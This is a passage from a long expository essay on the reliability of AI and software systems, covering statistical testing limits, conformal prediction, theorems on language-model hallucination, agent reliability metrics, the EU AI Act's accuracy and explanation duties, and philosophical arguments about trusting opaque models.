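This reply is convincing for the tank but much less so for a chatbot. Engineers have tested their models of steel for more than a century and know roughly which errors to allow for. No comparable model of human readers exists, and one conservative enough to be safe might rule out every useful answer. Even for the tank, the proof depends on the sensor. The world model does not include ice, so the proof can be free of errors and still not cover the case where ice blocks the pipe to the sensor. The reading then stays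 constant while the pressure rises, and the alarm does not sound.

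## Statistical reliability

A proof about the alarm doesn't cover a frozen pipe that the world model leaves out. A record of how the alarm performs in the plant does count such failures, provided that pipes freeze while someone is keeping the record. Statistical reliability rests on records of this kind. It is a bound on how often a system fails when its inputs come from a stated source. If $\mu$ is the probability distribution of those inputs, the failure rate is

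$$r = \Pr_{x \sim \mu}[\text{the system's output for } x \text{ is wrong}].$$

A low failure rate allows wrong outputs on some inputs, even on infinitely many, and doesn't identify them.

The two-neuron alarm is wrong only at pressures from −0.0005 up to the limit. If the pressures are spread evenly from −1 to 1, its failure rate is 0.0005/2, or 1 in 4,000. But if a control system keeps the pressure between −0.001 and the limit, and the pressures are spread evenly over that range, the alarm is wrong half the time. A larger weight can make both rates as small as desired, although no alarm program is right at every pressure.

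Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, point out that software doesn't wear out as hardware does, and is either correct or incorrect with respect to its specification. In all these cases, the program's failures look random only because its inputs arrive at random. A failure rate therefore describes a program together with a source of inputs. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, mention that an operating system's reliability differs greatly between sites, and that nobody knew how to convert a rate measured in one environment into a rate for another.

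### What a clean record shows

Suppose a tester runs a system on $n$ inputs drawn independently from the source and sees no failure. If the failure rate is $p$, the probability of such a clean record is $(1-p)^n$. This is 5% when

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n},$$

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. The tester can therefore state with 95% confidence that the rate is at most $3/n$. With 3,000 clean trials, the bound is one in a thousand.

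"95% confidence" describes how the test behaves: if the true failure rate were above $3/n$, the chance of seeing no errors in $n$ trials would be less than 5%. For example, the two-neuron alarm has a failure rate of 0.025%, so it has a 78% chance of passing 1,000 evenly spread trials without an error. The tester would then correctly report a failure rate of at most 0.3%, but would be wrong to conclude that the alarm is always right.

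The trials must be independent. A sensor that reports ten times a second produces 36,000 readings in an hour, but if the pressure barely moves, the readings test the alarm in only one situation. The tester must also know the right answer for each trial. That is simple for the alarm, but a person has to label every street photograph.

For a system that runs continuously, failures are counted per hour instead of per trial. Showing with 95% confidence that it fails at most once in $10^9$ hours takes about 3 billion failure-free hours, or 340,000 years. Running ten thousand copies in parallel would shorten this to 34 years.

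Littlewood and Strigini quote a requirement of this size for civil aircraft, of fewer than $10^{-9}$ catastrophic failure conditions per hour. They calculate that at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure in 30 years, so the requirement doesn't seem too strict for one of an aircraft's many critical systems. The requirement as they quote it excludes software faults, but they start from the premise that software shouldn't be exempt where engineers quantify other risks.

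Butler and Finelli work with a failure probability of $10^{-9}$ for a ten-hour flight, which is ten times stricter than $10^{-9}$ per hour. If a system exactly meets this requirement, someone testing a single copy would wait an average of $10^{10}$ hours, or over a million years, for the first failure.

One might hope to do better with Bayesian statistics, which combine test results with prior beliefs. Littlewood and Strigini consider an observer who starts with no opinion about the failure rate and then sees $t_0$ hours without a failure. For this observer, the probability that the system survives another $t$ hours is

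$$\frac{t_0}{t_0 + t}.$$

After a thousand hours of testing without failure, the chance of another thousand without failure is only 1/2. For the risk of failure on a ten-hour flight to be $10^{-9}$, the failure-free test time $t_0$ must be about $10^{10}$ hours, the same as Butler and Finelli's average. An observer with stronger prior beliefs needs less testing, but then most of the confidence comes from those beliefs. In one example, an observer who can test for only $10^3$ hours, and wants to conclude that the system has an even chance of lasting $10^6$ hours, essentially has to believe this before testing begins.

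### Attempts to shorten the test

Developers normally repair a program when it fails, so one could try to predict its final reliability from how fast it improves. But improvement tends to slow, because frequent faults tend to show up first and the ones that remain are rarer. In one set of test data that Littlewood and Strigini analyse, the total testing time after 40 failures was 22 times the estimated mean time to the next failure, and after 130 failures it was 70 times. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running. Butler and Finelli extrapolate the trend for another program until it meets their reliability requirement, and calculate that finding the last fault alone would take about 340,000 years.

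A repair can also introduce a new fault, so a cautious tester restarts the count after each repair. This is a serious restriction for neural networks because retraining may change every weight, in which case the old test results are for a different function.

Another idea is to have separate teams write several versions of a program and let the versions vote. If two versions each fail independently on one input in a thousand, both fail on one in a million. But some inputs are harder than others. Suppose 1% of inputs are hard, and each version independently fails on a tenth of these and on no others. Each still fails on one input in a thousand, but both fail on one in 10,000, a hundred times more often than if all their failures were independent. Littlewood and Strigini report that separately written versions did improve reliability in experiments, but by much less than if the failures had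 been independent. Two alarm programs from different teams would probably both be weakest near the limit.

A developer's good reputation doesn't close the gap either. An observer with no prior opinion who has seen a development method succeed in all ten attempts should expect the next attempt to succeed with probability 11/12, which leaves a one-in-twelve chance that the new system misses its requirement.

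Faster tests help when a system rarely receives inputs. Butler and Finelli calculate that a system that receives one input a month, and takes a tenth of a second to test on each, needs an expected 16 days of testing at their level of reliability. An emergency shutdown system might qualify if a simulator can reproduce the emergencies realistically. A flight control system does not qualify, because it receives at least ten inputs a second.

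These obstacles concern extreme reliability requirements, but many systems have modest ones. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, argues that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in all. Standards are therefore unlikely to require quantification, and a developer who only follows a standard may miss opportunities to reduce risk. However, according to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-related electronic systems, does recommend probabilistic testing, while recognising that it can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability.

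### Conformal prediction

Besides measuring a finished system's failure rate, one can design its outputs to achieve a chosen rate. Conformal prediction does this by replacing a single answer with a set that contains the right answer in, say, 90% of cases.

Suppose the plant has a cheap gauge of unknown quality. An engineer compares it with an accurate reference instrument 99 times and records each error. These errors are the *scores*, and the 99 comparisons are the *calibration cases*. The engineer sorts the scores and takes the 90th smallest, say 0.012. From then on, the program treats a reading of 0.030 as the range from 0.018 to 0.042, which is entirely above the limit, so the alarm sounds. It treats a reading of 0.005 as the range from −0.007 to 0.017, which includes the limit, so it lights its lamp and leaves the decision to an operator.

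The range contains the true pressure with a probability of at least 90%. Consider the 99 old errors and the new one together. If nothing distinguishes the new occasion from the old ones, the new error is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100. It is no larger than the 90th smallest of the old errors if its rank is at most 90, and the probability of this is 90/100. (Ties can only raise it.) With $n$ calibration cases and an error level $\alpha$, the engineer takes the score with rank

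$$\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil,$$

where the brackets mean rounding up.

The method works the same way for a neural classifier. A common score is 1 minus the probability the network gives the right class. If the 90th smallest score is 0.8, the prediction set for a new image contains every class to which the network gives a probability of at least 0.2, for instance "pedestrian" and "cyclist". If the network's probabilities are inaccurate, the sets become larger or less informative, but they still contain the right class at least 90% of the time.

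With 99 calibration cases and an error level of 1%, the rule selects the largest score. An error level of 0.1% calls for the 100th smallest of 99 scores, which doesn't exist, so the set has to include every possible answer. Useful sets at error level $\alpha$ require at least $1/\alpha - 1$ calibration cases. An error level of $10^{-9}$ would take nearly a billion, so the method still needs a very large number of cases to demonstrate very low failure rates.

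The proof assumes only that the cases are *exchangeable*, meaning that every order of the 100 occasions is equally likely. Independent draws from one source are exchangeable, but the errors of a gauge that drifts with age are not, because later errors tend to be larger than earlier ones. The engineer must also choose the score before looking at the calibration cases, because a network usually makes smaller errors on cases it was trained on than on new ones.

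The 90% is an average in two other ways. First, it averages over the calibration cases that the engineer might have drawn. With 99 cases and no tied scores, the coverage from a particular calibration varies around 90% with a standard deviation of about three percentage points. Second, it averages over all readings, including those for which the program lights the lamp. If the lamp lights for half the readings and every missed range falls in the other half, up to 20% of the ranges behind the alarm's actual signals can be wrong.

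### Averages and individual cases

Suppose a gauge is accurate in calm weather and useless in storms, and a tenth of its readings are taken in storms. A method that is always right in calm weather and always wrong in storms is then right 90% of the time, but this doesn't help an operator who reads the gauge during a storm.

*The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes *marginal* coverage, an average over cases that conformal prediction guarantees, from *conditional* coverage, which would hold for each individual case. It starts from the known result that no useful method has exact conditional coverage without assumptions about the data source. *Conditional predictive inference with $L^k$-coverage control* (2025) credits this result to Vovk and colleagues and adds the condition that the inputs vary continuously. Under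 that condition, a method with exact conditional coverage for every data source must give trivial prediction sets.

The reason is that a finite data set leaves gaps. Suppose a method usually returns a range that excludes a pressure of 0.5 when the reading is exactly 0.3. Now consider a second source that behaves like the first, except that readings within some tiny distance of 0.3 always come with a true pressure of 0.5. If that distance is small enough, the calibration data almost certainly contain no such reading, so the method receives the same data as before and usually returns the same range, which is now wrong. To be right at least 90% of the time at every reading, whatever the source, the method would have to include 0.5 about 90% of the time, and likewise every other pressure. A method that ignored the gauge, and returned the whole interval from −1 to 1 nine times out of ten and nothing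 the tenth time, would do as well.

This resembles the argument about the alarm, where finitely many approximations couldn't distinguish a pressure of 0 from one just below it. In both cases, a finite amount of information is consistent with two situations that need different answers. But with the alarm, we know the correct answer for every pressure, and the program lacks only the exact pressure. In the statistical case, even an exact gauge reading wouldn't help, because nobody has observed what happens at that reading.

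Quantization removes the computational difficulty, but it only reduces the statistical one to a finite amount of work. For a gauge with 2,001 possible readings and an error level of 10%, an engineer needs at least nine calibration cases for each reading, or about 18,000 in total. With photographs, the same image would never appear nine times. An assumption about the source, such as that the gauge's errors change slowly with pressure, would help much more than quantization, but the guarantee would then depend on that assumption.

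A guarantee for each group, rather than for each individual, is often enough. An engineer who knows about the storms can get one by calibrating separately for storms and for calm weather, but this requires enough data from each group, and the engineer has to identify the groups in advance. Alternatively, the engineer can lower the overall error level to 1%. Any group that makes up at least a tenth of all cases then has an error rate of at most 10%, even if nobody has identified it, because a group containing every error would have a rate of at most 0.01/0.1. This makes the ranges wider for everybody. Barber and colleagues study such compromises, and *Conditional predictive inference with $L^k$-coverage control* reports that they found even relaxed targets inherently difficult. It also lists similar impossibility results for estimating the mean or median outcome at a given input.

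### Is hallucination inevitable?

A language model *hallucinates* when it generates plausible text that is false or nonsensical. Two papers apply the strict and the statistical notions of trustworthiness to this problem.

Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (*Hallucination is Inevitable*, 2024) treat a language model as a program that takes any finite string of characters as a question and returns an answer. The ground truth $f$ gives the one correct answer to each question. A model hallucinates with respect to $f$ if, at every stage of its training, it gets at least one question wrong. They ask whether a single training procedure can prevent hallucination for every possible $f$.

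It can't, and the proof uses Georg Cantor's diagonal argument. List all the models that some program can generate, counting each stage of training as a separate model, and list all the questions. Then choose the truth so that it contradicts the first model on the first question, the second model on the second question, and so on. With numbers as answers, the beginning might look like this:

| | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 |
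|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | **4** | 7 | 1 |
| Model 2 | 4 | **2** | 1 |
| Model 3 | 9 | 2 | **5** |
| Truth A: diagonal answer plus 1 | 5 | 3 | 6 |
| Truth B: larger than the answers of all models up to the diagonal | 5 | 8 | 6 |

Under truth A, every model is wrong at least once. Under truth B, Model 1 is wrong on every question, Model 2 on every question from the second onwards, Model 3 on every question from the third onwards, and so on, so every model on the list is wrong on infinitely many questions. Both truths are computable, since a program can run the models and work out the answers.

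A correct program for the ground truth exists, but none of the listed training procedures ever produces one. This is the pattern of a Type 2 failure. Continuity plays no role, because questions are strings of characters and a computer can tell any two of them apart.

Xu and colleagues prove that for every model there is *some* ground truth on which it fails, which they construct from the model's own answers. They conclude that hallucination cannot be eliminated in the real world, since their formal world is part of it, but this doesn't follow from the proof. By the same standard, a pocket calculator that always adds correctly hallucinates, because there is a possible world in which the right answer to 2 + 2 is 5. The theorem doesn't settle whether a model can be right about the actual world, which is what users want to know.

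Xu and colleagues also discuss exceptions to the theorem. A model that refuses to answer never hallucinates, and the theorem doesn't apply to a model that receives information about $f$ other than through examples, such as from a database. They also list tasks that would take existing models too long, which are a more tangible limit. For example, no model that runs in polynomial time can list all strings of $n$ letters over a two-letter alphabet for every $n$. For $n = 40$, there are over a trillion such strings. They acknowledge that their work offers little insight from a probabilistic perspective.

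Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025) take that perspective in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*. They allow each question to have several acceptable answers, and first strengthen the negative result by showing that a single ground truth makes every computable model hallucinate infinitely often. No program can compute acceptable answers for this ground truth, so the failure is Type 1.

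They then define the hallucination probability as the probability that a model's answer to a question from a given source is unacceptable. Their main theorem states that some training procedure can, with high probability, bring this as close to zero as anyone likes. It works for every ground truth, including the one just described, on these conditions:

- The training questions come independently from the same source as the users' questions.
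- Every training answer is acceptable. (Suzuki and colleagues say that it would essentially be enough if the most frequent answer to each question were.)
- There are enough training examples.

The procedure in the proof is a program that memorises its training data. If a question is in that data, the program returns the stored answer, and otherwise it returns an empty string. There are infinitely many possible questions, but only finitely many up to any given length, and the probability of a longer one approaches zero as that length grows. With enough examples, the data almost certainly include nearly every question a user is likely to ask.

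The two results are compatible because an infinite set can have a tiny probability. If the number $i$ comes up with probability $1/2^{i+1}$, for $i = 0, 1, 2, \dots$, the infinitely many numbers from 30 upwards have a total probability of $1/2^{30}$, about one in a billion. Similarly, a model could be right on every question of up to a million characters and wrong on all longer ones, so that it would hallucinate on infinitely many inputs without any user noticing.

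Suzuki and colleagues don't propose the memorising program for practical use, because it needs too much data. With 26 letters and a space, there are about $4 \times 10^{28}$ strings of 20 characters, and covering all questions of that length could take even more examples. They argue that no other procedure avoids this without further assumptions about language, and they prove a lower bound on the number of examples that can also grow exponentially with the length of the questions. But the length in this bound may be much shorter than the length the program has to cover. For instance, if the only guarantee about short questions is that at least 1% of questions have no more than one character, the lower bound is at most 2,800 examples.

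The memorising program's stored answers are all acceptable, so it fails only when it gives an empty reply. If an empty reply counted as "I don't know", the program would never hallucinate, whatever its training data left out, and the theorem would be about how often a perfectly cautious program can answer.

Without some knowledge of how long users' questions are, no amount of training data chosen in advance can guarantee a low hallucination probability. Suzuki and colleagues prove that for any training procedure and any number of examples, there is a ground truth and a source of questions for which the expected hallucination probability is at least 1/2. The probability still falls to zero as the data grow, but nobody can know beforehand how much data will make it low enough. The revising alarm had a similar defect because it settled on the right signal at an unknown time. Here, though, a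 tester can draw 3,000 new questions from the source and check the answers. If all are acceptable, the tester can conclude with 95% confidence that the hallucination probability is at most one in a thousand.

Xu and colleagues cite work by Kalai and Vempala that puts a lower bound on how often *calibrated* language models hallucinate, even with perfect training data. A calibrated model's probabilities match actual frequencies. The memorising program is not designed to be calibrated, so the bound need not apply to it.

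The inevitability claim holds only in the sense that no training procedure can guarantee correct answers to every question under every possible ground truth. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) infers from the theorem that the aim should shift from eliminating hallucination to reducing and managing it, using external sources and human intervention. That may be good advice, but the error rates of actual models support it better than the diagonal argument does. Suzuki and colleagues are right that when a chatbot invents a court case, the cause is its data or algorithms.

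The paper's own claim of negligibility also has limits. It justifies the word "negligible" by analogy with information theory, where engineers accept data compression that has a tiny probability of losing information, and it grants that the acceptable level depends on the application. The theorem doesn't guarantee that any single answer is correct, and it assumes that users' questions resemble the training questions. That assumption doesn't hold when someone searches for questions that make the model fail.

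### An agent that succeeds nine times out of ten

An AI agent is a system, usually built around a language model, that carries out tasks by taking actions such as browsing the web or changing a database. Its developers typically report the share of test tasks it completes. Two agents with the same share can behave quite differently. Suppose agent A completes every task with a probability of 90%, independently each time, while agent B always completes nine tasks out of ten and never completes the tenth:

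| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Average success | 90% | 90% |
| At least one success in eight attempts at a task | 99.999999% | 90% |
| Eight successes in eight attempts at a task | 43% | 90% |

The 43% is $0.9^8$. Researchers call the quantity in the second row pass@8 and the one in the third pass^8. If someone can check the results, agent A is the better choice, because it will succeed if it tries again. If nobody checks, agent B is the better choice, because its users can learn which tasks not to give it. By the same arithmetic, an agent that completes each step of an eight-step job 90% of the time, independently of the other steps, completes the whole job 43% of the time.

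Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, measure such differences. Drawing on practice in aviation, nuclear power and other safety-critical fields, they divide reliability into four dimensions with twelve metrics between them:

- *Consistency:* does the agent do the same thing when it repeats a task?
- *Robustness:* does it cope with reworded instructions, changed data formats and faulty tools?
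- *Predictability:* does its stated confidence match its success?
- *Safety:* how often does it break rules, and how serious are the consequences?

The study tested agents built on 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. It used two test sets: GAIA, which has 165 tasks for a general assistant, and τ-bench, which simulates an airline's customer service. Other researchers had found errors in 24 of τ-bench's 50 airline tasks, so the study used the remaining 26. Each agent attempted each task five times, with random word choice switched off where the model allowed it. The study also tested the agents on five rewordings of every instruction and in runs where tools failed with a probability of 0.2.

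Over these two years, reliability improved much less than accuracy, with moderate gains on τ-bench and barely noticeable ones on GAIA. Agents often solved a task on some attempts but not on others. They tended to choose similar kinds of actions on each attempt, but in a different order. Most handled tool failures well, but many did worse with rephrased instructions. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, possibly because larger models have more ways to approach a task.

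Predictability matters for any system that is supposed to abstain when unsure. Calibration improved noticeably in recent models, so tasks completed with 80% confidence came closer to succeeding 80% of the time. But an agent that reports 80% confidence on every task, and succeeds on 80% of them, is perfectly calibrated without helping its user decide which results to check. To help with that, its confidence must be higher on successes than on failures. The ability to tell successes from failures generally improved on τ-bench but not noticeably on GAIA, where some of the newest models were worse than older ones.

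A failure rate also counts a misspelt name and a deleted database equally. Rabanser and colleagues weight each broken rule as 0.25, 0.5 or 1 by severity, and multiply the average severity by the frequency of violations. They leave safety out of the overall score, because an agent that is harmless 99% of the time and catastrophic otherwise would look good on average. Recent models broke far fewer rules on τ-bench. The most common violation was charging or refunding the wrong amount.

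The metrics are less independent of accuracy than claimed. The overall measure of predictability is 1 minus the average squared difference between the agent's confidence and the outcome (1 for success, 0 for failure). An agent that succeeds on half its tasks and reports 50% confidence each time scores 0.75, while one that succeeds on 90% and reports 90% each time scores 0.91. Both agents' confidence matches their success rate, but the more accurate agent scores higher. Some of the measured improvement in predictability could therefore come from better performance.

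The test sets are also small for judging reliability. Even if an agent had completed all 26 τ-bench tasks, its failure rate on similar tasks could be as high as 11% at 95% confidence. Repeating each task five times reveals inconsistency but doesn't add new tasks. Rabanser and colleagues themselves name other limitations, including that a language model judged the violations and that each test set used only one way of connecting the models to their tools.

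The reliability an agent needs depends on who acts on its output. Rabanser and colleagues observe that many programmers use coding assistants despite their mistakes because a person reviews the code before it takes effect. An agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be a good assistant, but they think it could be unacceptable as an autonomous system.

### Longer tasks and longer journeys

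Success also depends on how long a task is. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, expresses this as a *time horizon*, the length of task that a model completes with a stated probability, usually 50% or 80%. A task's length is the time it takes a skilled person.

A horizon at 50% can sound more impressive than it is for someone who needs dependable work. Suppose a model has the same small chance of a fatal mistake in every minute of a task. If its 50% horizon is $h$, it completes a task of length $t$ with probability $2^{-t/h}$. For a horizon of ten hours, this gives:

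| Required success rate | Longest task |
|---|---|
| 50% | 10 hours |
| 80% | 3.2 hours |
| 99% | 9 minutes |
| 99.9% | 52 seconds |

Real models may not follow this formula. A model that corrects its mistakes will do better on long tasks than the formula predicts, and one that lacks a necessary skill may fail on short tasks too. A horizon is also an average over the tasks in a test set, so a 50% horizon of ten hours could mean that the model always completes half of the ten-hour tasks and always fails the other half.

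Statistical testing is more feasible for driving than for agents or aircraft. In the United States, a little over one person dies for every 100 million miles driven. At an average of 30 miles an hour, that distance takes 3.3 million hours, so the rate is about $3 \times 10^{-7}$ deaths per hour. This is just inside the range that Butler and Finelli call moderate reliability, which ends at $10^{-7}$. To show with 95% confidence that its driverless cars cause less than one death per 100 million miles, a company needs 300 million miles without a death, or about 470 million if one death occurs. A fleet of 2,000 cars that each cover 50,000 miles a year would drive 300 million miles in three years.

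Injuries and minor collisions are much more frequent than deaths, so a company can compare its cars' rates of these with human drivers' rates far sooner. A lower rate of minor collisions suggests a lower rate of deaths but doesn't establish it, since a car might avoid minor collisions and still make rare, deadly mistakes. The comparison also has to use the same source of inputs, so if the cars drive only in certain cities and in good weather, they should be compared with people driving in those cities in good weather. If the company updates its software during those three years, an earlier program that is no longer in use will have driven part of the distance.

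## Whether trust and the law require verifiable correctness

A company whose driverless cars have covered 300 million miles without a death has good evidence about its fleet. It still can't guarantee that the next decision of any one car will be right. Whether that is a defect depends on what justifies people in trusting a system, and on what the law requires. Two papers from the Munich group suggest that the law may require more than digital computers can deliver. Put together, they contain an argument with four steps:

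1. Law and society demand that automated decisions be accurate and retraceable.
2. Only a correct and transparent implementation can meet this demand.
3. On digital hardware, such an implementation exists only for computable problems.
4. Many of the problems that people give to deep learning are not computable.

Boche and colleagues conclude that legal requirements such as transparency and a right to explanation "may be impossible to satisfy on digital hardware". They use computability only as a proxy for what the law might demand, and the main text of their AI Act paper cites a parliamentary briefing on the Act rather than particular articles. Their argument requires "accurate" and "transparent" to mean the same in the law as in the theorems, but the Act's articles use these words differently.

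### What the AI Act demands

The Act's main duties concern high-risk AI systems. Annex III lists sensitive uses such as hiring, marking exams, credit scoring and border control. Annex I lists EU product safety laws, and an AI system can be high-risk because it is part of a product these laws cover, such as a medical device or a lift.

The European Commission's *Article 15*, an online copy of the text before amendments in 2026, requires high-risk systems to "achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity". The instructions for use must state the level of accuracy and the metrics used to measure it. The system must also be "as resilient as possible" to errors and faults. The Commission is to encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods.

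A duty to declare a level of accuracy makes sense only if levels below perfection are lawful, since otherwise every system would declare the same level. Benchmarks also measure how often a system is right, which is statistical reliability. Other provisions of the Act also allow for imperfection. The Commission's 2021 proposal required training data to be "free of errors and complete", but the Act adopted in 2024 requires this only "to the best extent possible". Under Article 9, providers must reduce risks until the remaining risk is acceptable, so the legislators expected some risk to remain.

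Article 13 covers transparency between the provider that develops a system and the deployer that uses it. According to the European Commission's *Article 13*, which includes the 2026 amendments, the system must be transparent enough for deployers to interpret its output and use it appropriately. The instructions must state the accuracy the deployer can expect and any known or foreseeable circumstances that may affect it.

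Suppose a company sells the two-neuron alarm to the operator of a gas network. The alarm would probably count as a high-risk system, since Annex III covers safety components in the supply of gas. The company can write in the instructions that the alarm gives a wrong signal for 1 in 4,000 readings if the pressures are spread evenly, that every error is a false alarm at a pressure less than 0.0005 below the limit, and that errors become far more common if a control system holds the pressure in that range. This is the kind of information that Article 13 requires, and the company can provide it even though the alarm isn't verifiably correct.

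Article 86 comes closest to a right to explanation. According to the European Commission's *Article 86*, a person can ask the deployer for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. The right applies only if the system is on the Annex III list, the decision has legal or similarly significant effects, and the person considers that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. Systems listed under critical infrastructure are excluded, so nobody could use Article 86 to ask about the gas alarm.

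The Munich group's versions of these demands are much stricter. Boche and colleagues describe a right to explanation as the right to know "the entirety of relevant factors" and the specific form each took.

| | The Munich group's notion | The AI Act | Who owes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | within any error bound chosen in advance, on every input | an appropriate, declared level | the provider |
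| Transparency | the outcome depends only on the input's value | deployers can interpret the output and use it appropriately | the provider, to the deployer |
| Explanation | all relevant factors and their specific form | the system's role and the decision's main elements | the deployer, to the person affected |

The Act's right to explanation, in Article 86, applies only where EU law doesn't already provide one, and the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) contains a similar right. An article published by AlgoSoc argues that Article 86 may therefore have little practical effect. The EU's Court of Justice interpreted the GDPR right in February 2025, in a case where an Austrian mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract worth ten euros a month because of an automated credit assessment. The court held that the customer was entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure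 and principles actually used, and that a complex mathematical formula would not be one. It might be enough to say how far different personal data would have changed the result.

Society may want more than the statutes grant. *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), a paper from the European consumer organisation BEUC, argues that explanations under Article 86 must enable consumers to challenge a decision effectively. Verifiable correctness would not enable them to do that. If a credit agency has recorded three late payments instead of one, even a program that computes the score perfectly will use the wrong number. To challenge the decision, the applicant needs to know that the program counted three late payments.

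Kutyniok raises a better objection to the Act's wording. She argues that automated certification requires a mathematical definition of terms such as "right to explanation", because otherwise companies will interpret them to suit their economic interests. She also points out that an explanation method must itself be reliable, which people often forget. The vagueness of "appropriate" is a weakness that a company could exploit. But a precise definition need not be strict. For example, "at most one error in 10,000 readings, measured on this test" is as precise as Borel-Turing computability.

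### Delayed duties and unfinished standards

Articles 13 and 15 do not yet apply. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), a law firm's summary, gives 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026 as the start date for systems on the Annex III list. *Article 113*, an unofficial copy of the amended timetable, gives 2 August 2028 for systems that are high-risk because of product safety law.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), also called the Digital Omnibus on AI, made the change. One stated reason is that the technical standards were late, which made compliance more burdensome than expected.

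The right to explanation in Article 86 seems to apply already. Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions* gives a general application date of 2 August 2026, and Article 86 isn't among the exceptions it lists. But the right covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that classify systems as high-risk don't apply until December 2027 at the earliest. It is unclear whether anyone can rely on the right before then.

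The standards will probably settle what "appropriate" means in practice. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC write a standard, and the Commission checks whether it accurately reflects the Act. If it does, the Commission publishes a reference to it in the Official Journal. Authorities then presume that a provider who follows the standard complies with the corresponding legal requirement.

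To speed this up, the two bodies decided in October 2025 to publish some standards without a formal vote if the preceding consultation had a positive result. According to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025), comments from the consultation then have to wait for the next version. The two bodies call the measure exceptional and temporary.

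One standard, EN 18286, has since been completed. Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* gives 14 October 2026 as the date from which it applies as a harmonised standard. The standard covers quality management, meaning how a provider organises and documents its work, so it doesn't set how accurate an alarm must be. Portail Qualité, a Luxembourg government website, still lists the standards on risk management and on a trustworthiness framework as under development. A future standard could require formal proofs of particular properties, but requiring correct output on every input would go well beyond Article 15.

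### Can we trust what we don't understand?

Justified trust could require more of a system than the law does. In *Grounds for Trust* (2018), the philosophers Juan Durán and Nico Formanek deny that it requires the system to be both correct and transparent. They argue that scientists can be justified in believing the results of a computer simulation even though no human could know everything relevant about the process, which often involves far too many steps for anyone to follow.

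Their view, *computational reliabilism*, adapts a theory of knowledge by Alvin Goldman. In Goldman's theory, a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it, even if the believer can't explain the process. People with good eyesight are justified in believing that there is a tree in front of them without knowing how the retina works. Durán and Formanek argue that a simulation can be a reliable process too, and name four sources of evidence that it is:

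- checks that the program solves its equations properly and that the results agree with measurements
- agreement between different models of the same phenomenon
- the record of successes and failures of the methods used
- the judgement of experts

In a later chapter, *Beyond transparency*, Durán extends the view to machine learning. He calls an algorithm reliable if people have specified, coded, used and maintained it with the help of "reliability indicators". These range from formal methods and performance metrics to the competence of experts and the research culture they work in. On this view, a proof about a network is one piece of evidence among several, and trust can be justified without it.

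The main difficulty for computational reliabilism is specifying which process has to be reliable. The two-neuron alarm is almost always right over the whole range of pressures, but much less often just below the limit. An operator who hears it is relying on a process that fits two descriptions, "this alarm" and "this alarm at pressures close to the limit". Whether the operator's belief is justified depends on which description counts, and computational reliabilism gives no rule for choosing one. Philosophers call this the generality problem. It also affects Goldman's theory, and it arises for the gauge that works in calm weather but not in storms.

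Alex London makes a similar case for medicine in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019), arguing that doctors have always relied on treatments they couldn't explain. They prescribed aspirin for most of a century before anyone knew how it relieves pain, and nobody is sure why lithium stabilises mood. Doctors were justified in using these treatments because they had been shown to work. London concludes that where knowledge of causes is incomplete, it is a mistake to prefer an explainable system to a more accurate one.

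He adds that explanations can mislead. Many harmful medical treatments were based on plausible theories. In the 1980s, doctors gave certain drugs to heart attack survivors because irregular heartbeats predicted sudden death and the drugs suppressed them. The reasoning was easy to follow, but when researchers ran a controlled trial, the patients who took the drugs died more often than those who took a placebo.

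Defenders of interpretability also have a medical example, which *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana et al., 2015) describes. In the 1990s, researchers trained several models to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could send low-risk patients home. A neural network was the most accurate. But a simpler system trained on the same data had learned the rule that asthma lowers the risk of death. The pattern was real, because hospitals sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, and the extra treatment saved many of them. A hospital that followed the rule and sent such patients home might have killed them. The researchers could read the rule in the simpler system but couldn't tell what the network had learned, so they rejected the network.

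More test data from the same hospitals would not have revealed the problem, since patients with asthma really did survive more often there. London could reply that he asks for evidence that a system works in its intended use, which high accuracy on old records does not provide. He would be right, but that evidence would have to come from a trial in which some patients with asthma were sent home. Reading the rule took less work and put nobody at risk.

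Cynthia Rudin goes further in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead* (2019). She argues that accuracy and interpretability do not usually conflict when the data consist of meaningful quantities such as age or number of arrests. She reports that a rule list short enough to fit on a card predicts rearrest about as accurately as COMPAS, a proprietary score that American courts use. She also observes that typing errors in the data behind such scores seem to be common. A defendant can find such an error when the prediction comes from a short list of rules.

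These replies show that being able to read a model helps people find hidden flaws and wrong data. This is a strong argument for interpretability in decisions about individuals, because a good average success rate does little to help a person whose file contains a mistake. London's argument is stronger for tasks like recognising pedestrians, where nobody has found an accurate set of readable rules.

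But neither side needs the Munich group's kind of transparency. Requiring it could mean excluding a program that anyone can read while admitting a network that nobody can read, and someone persuaded by Rudin has no reason to do that.

### Retracing a decision and proving it correct

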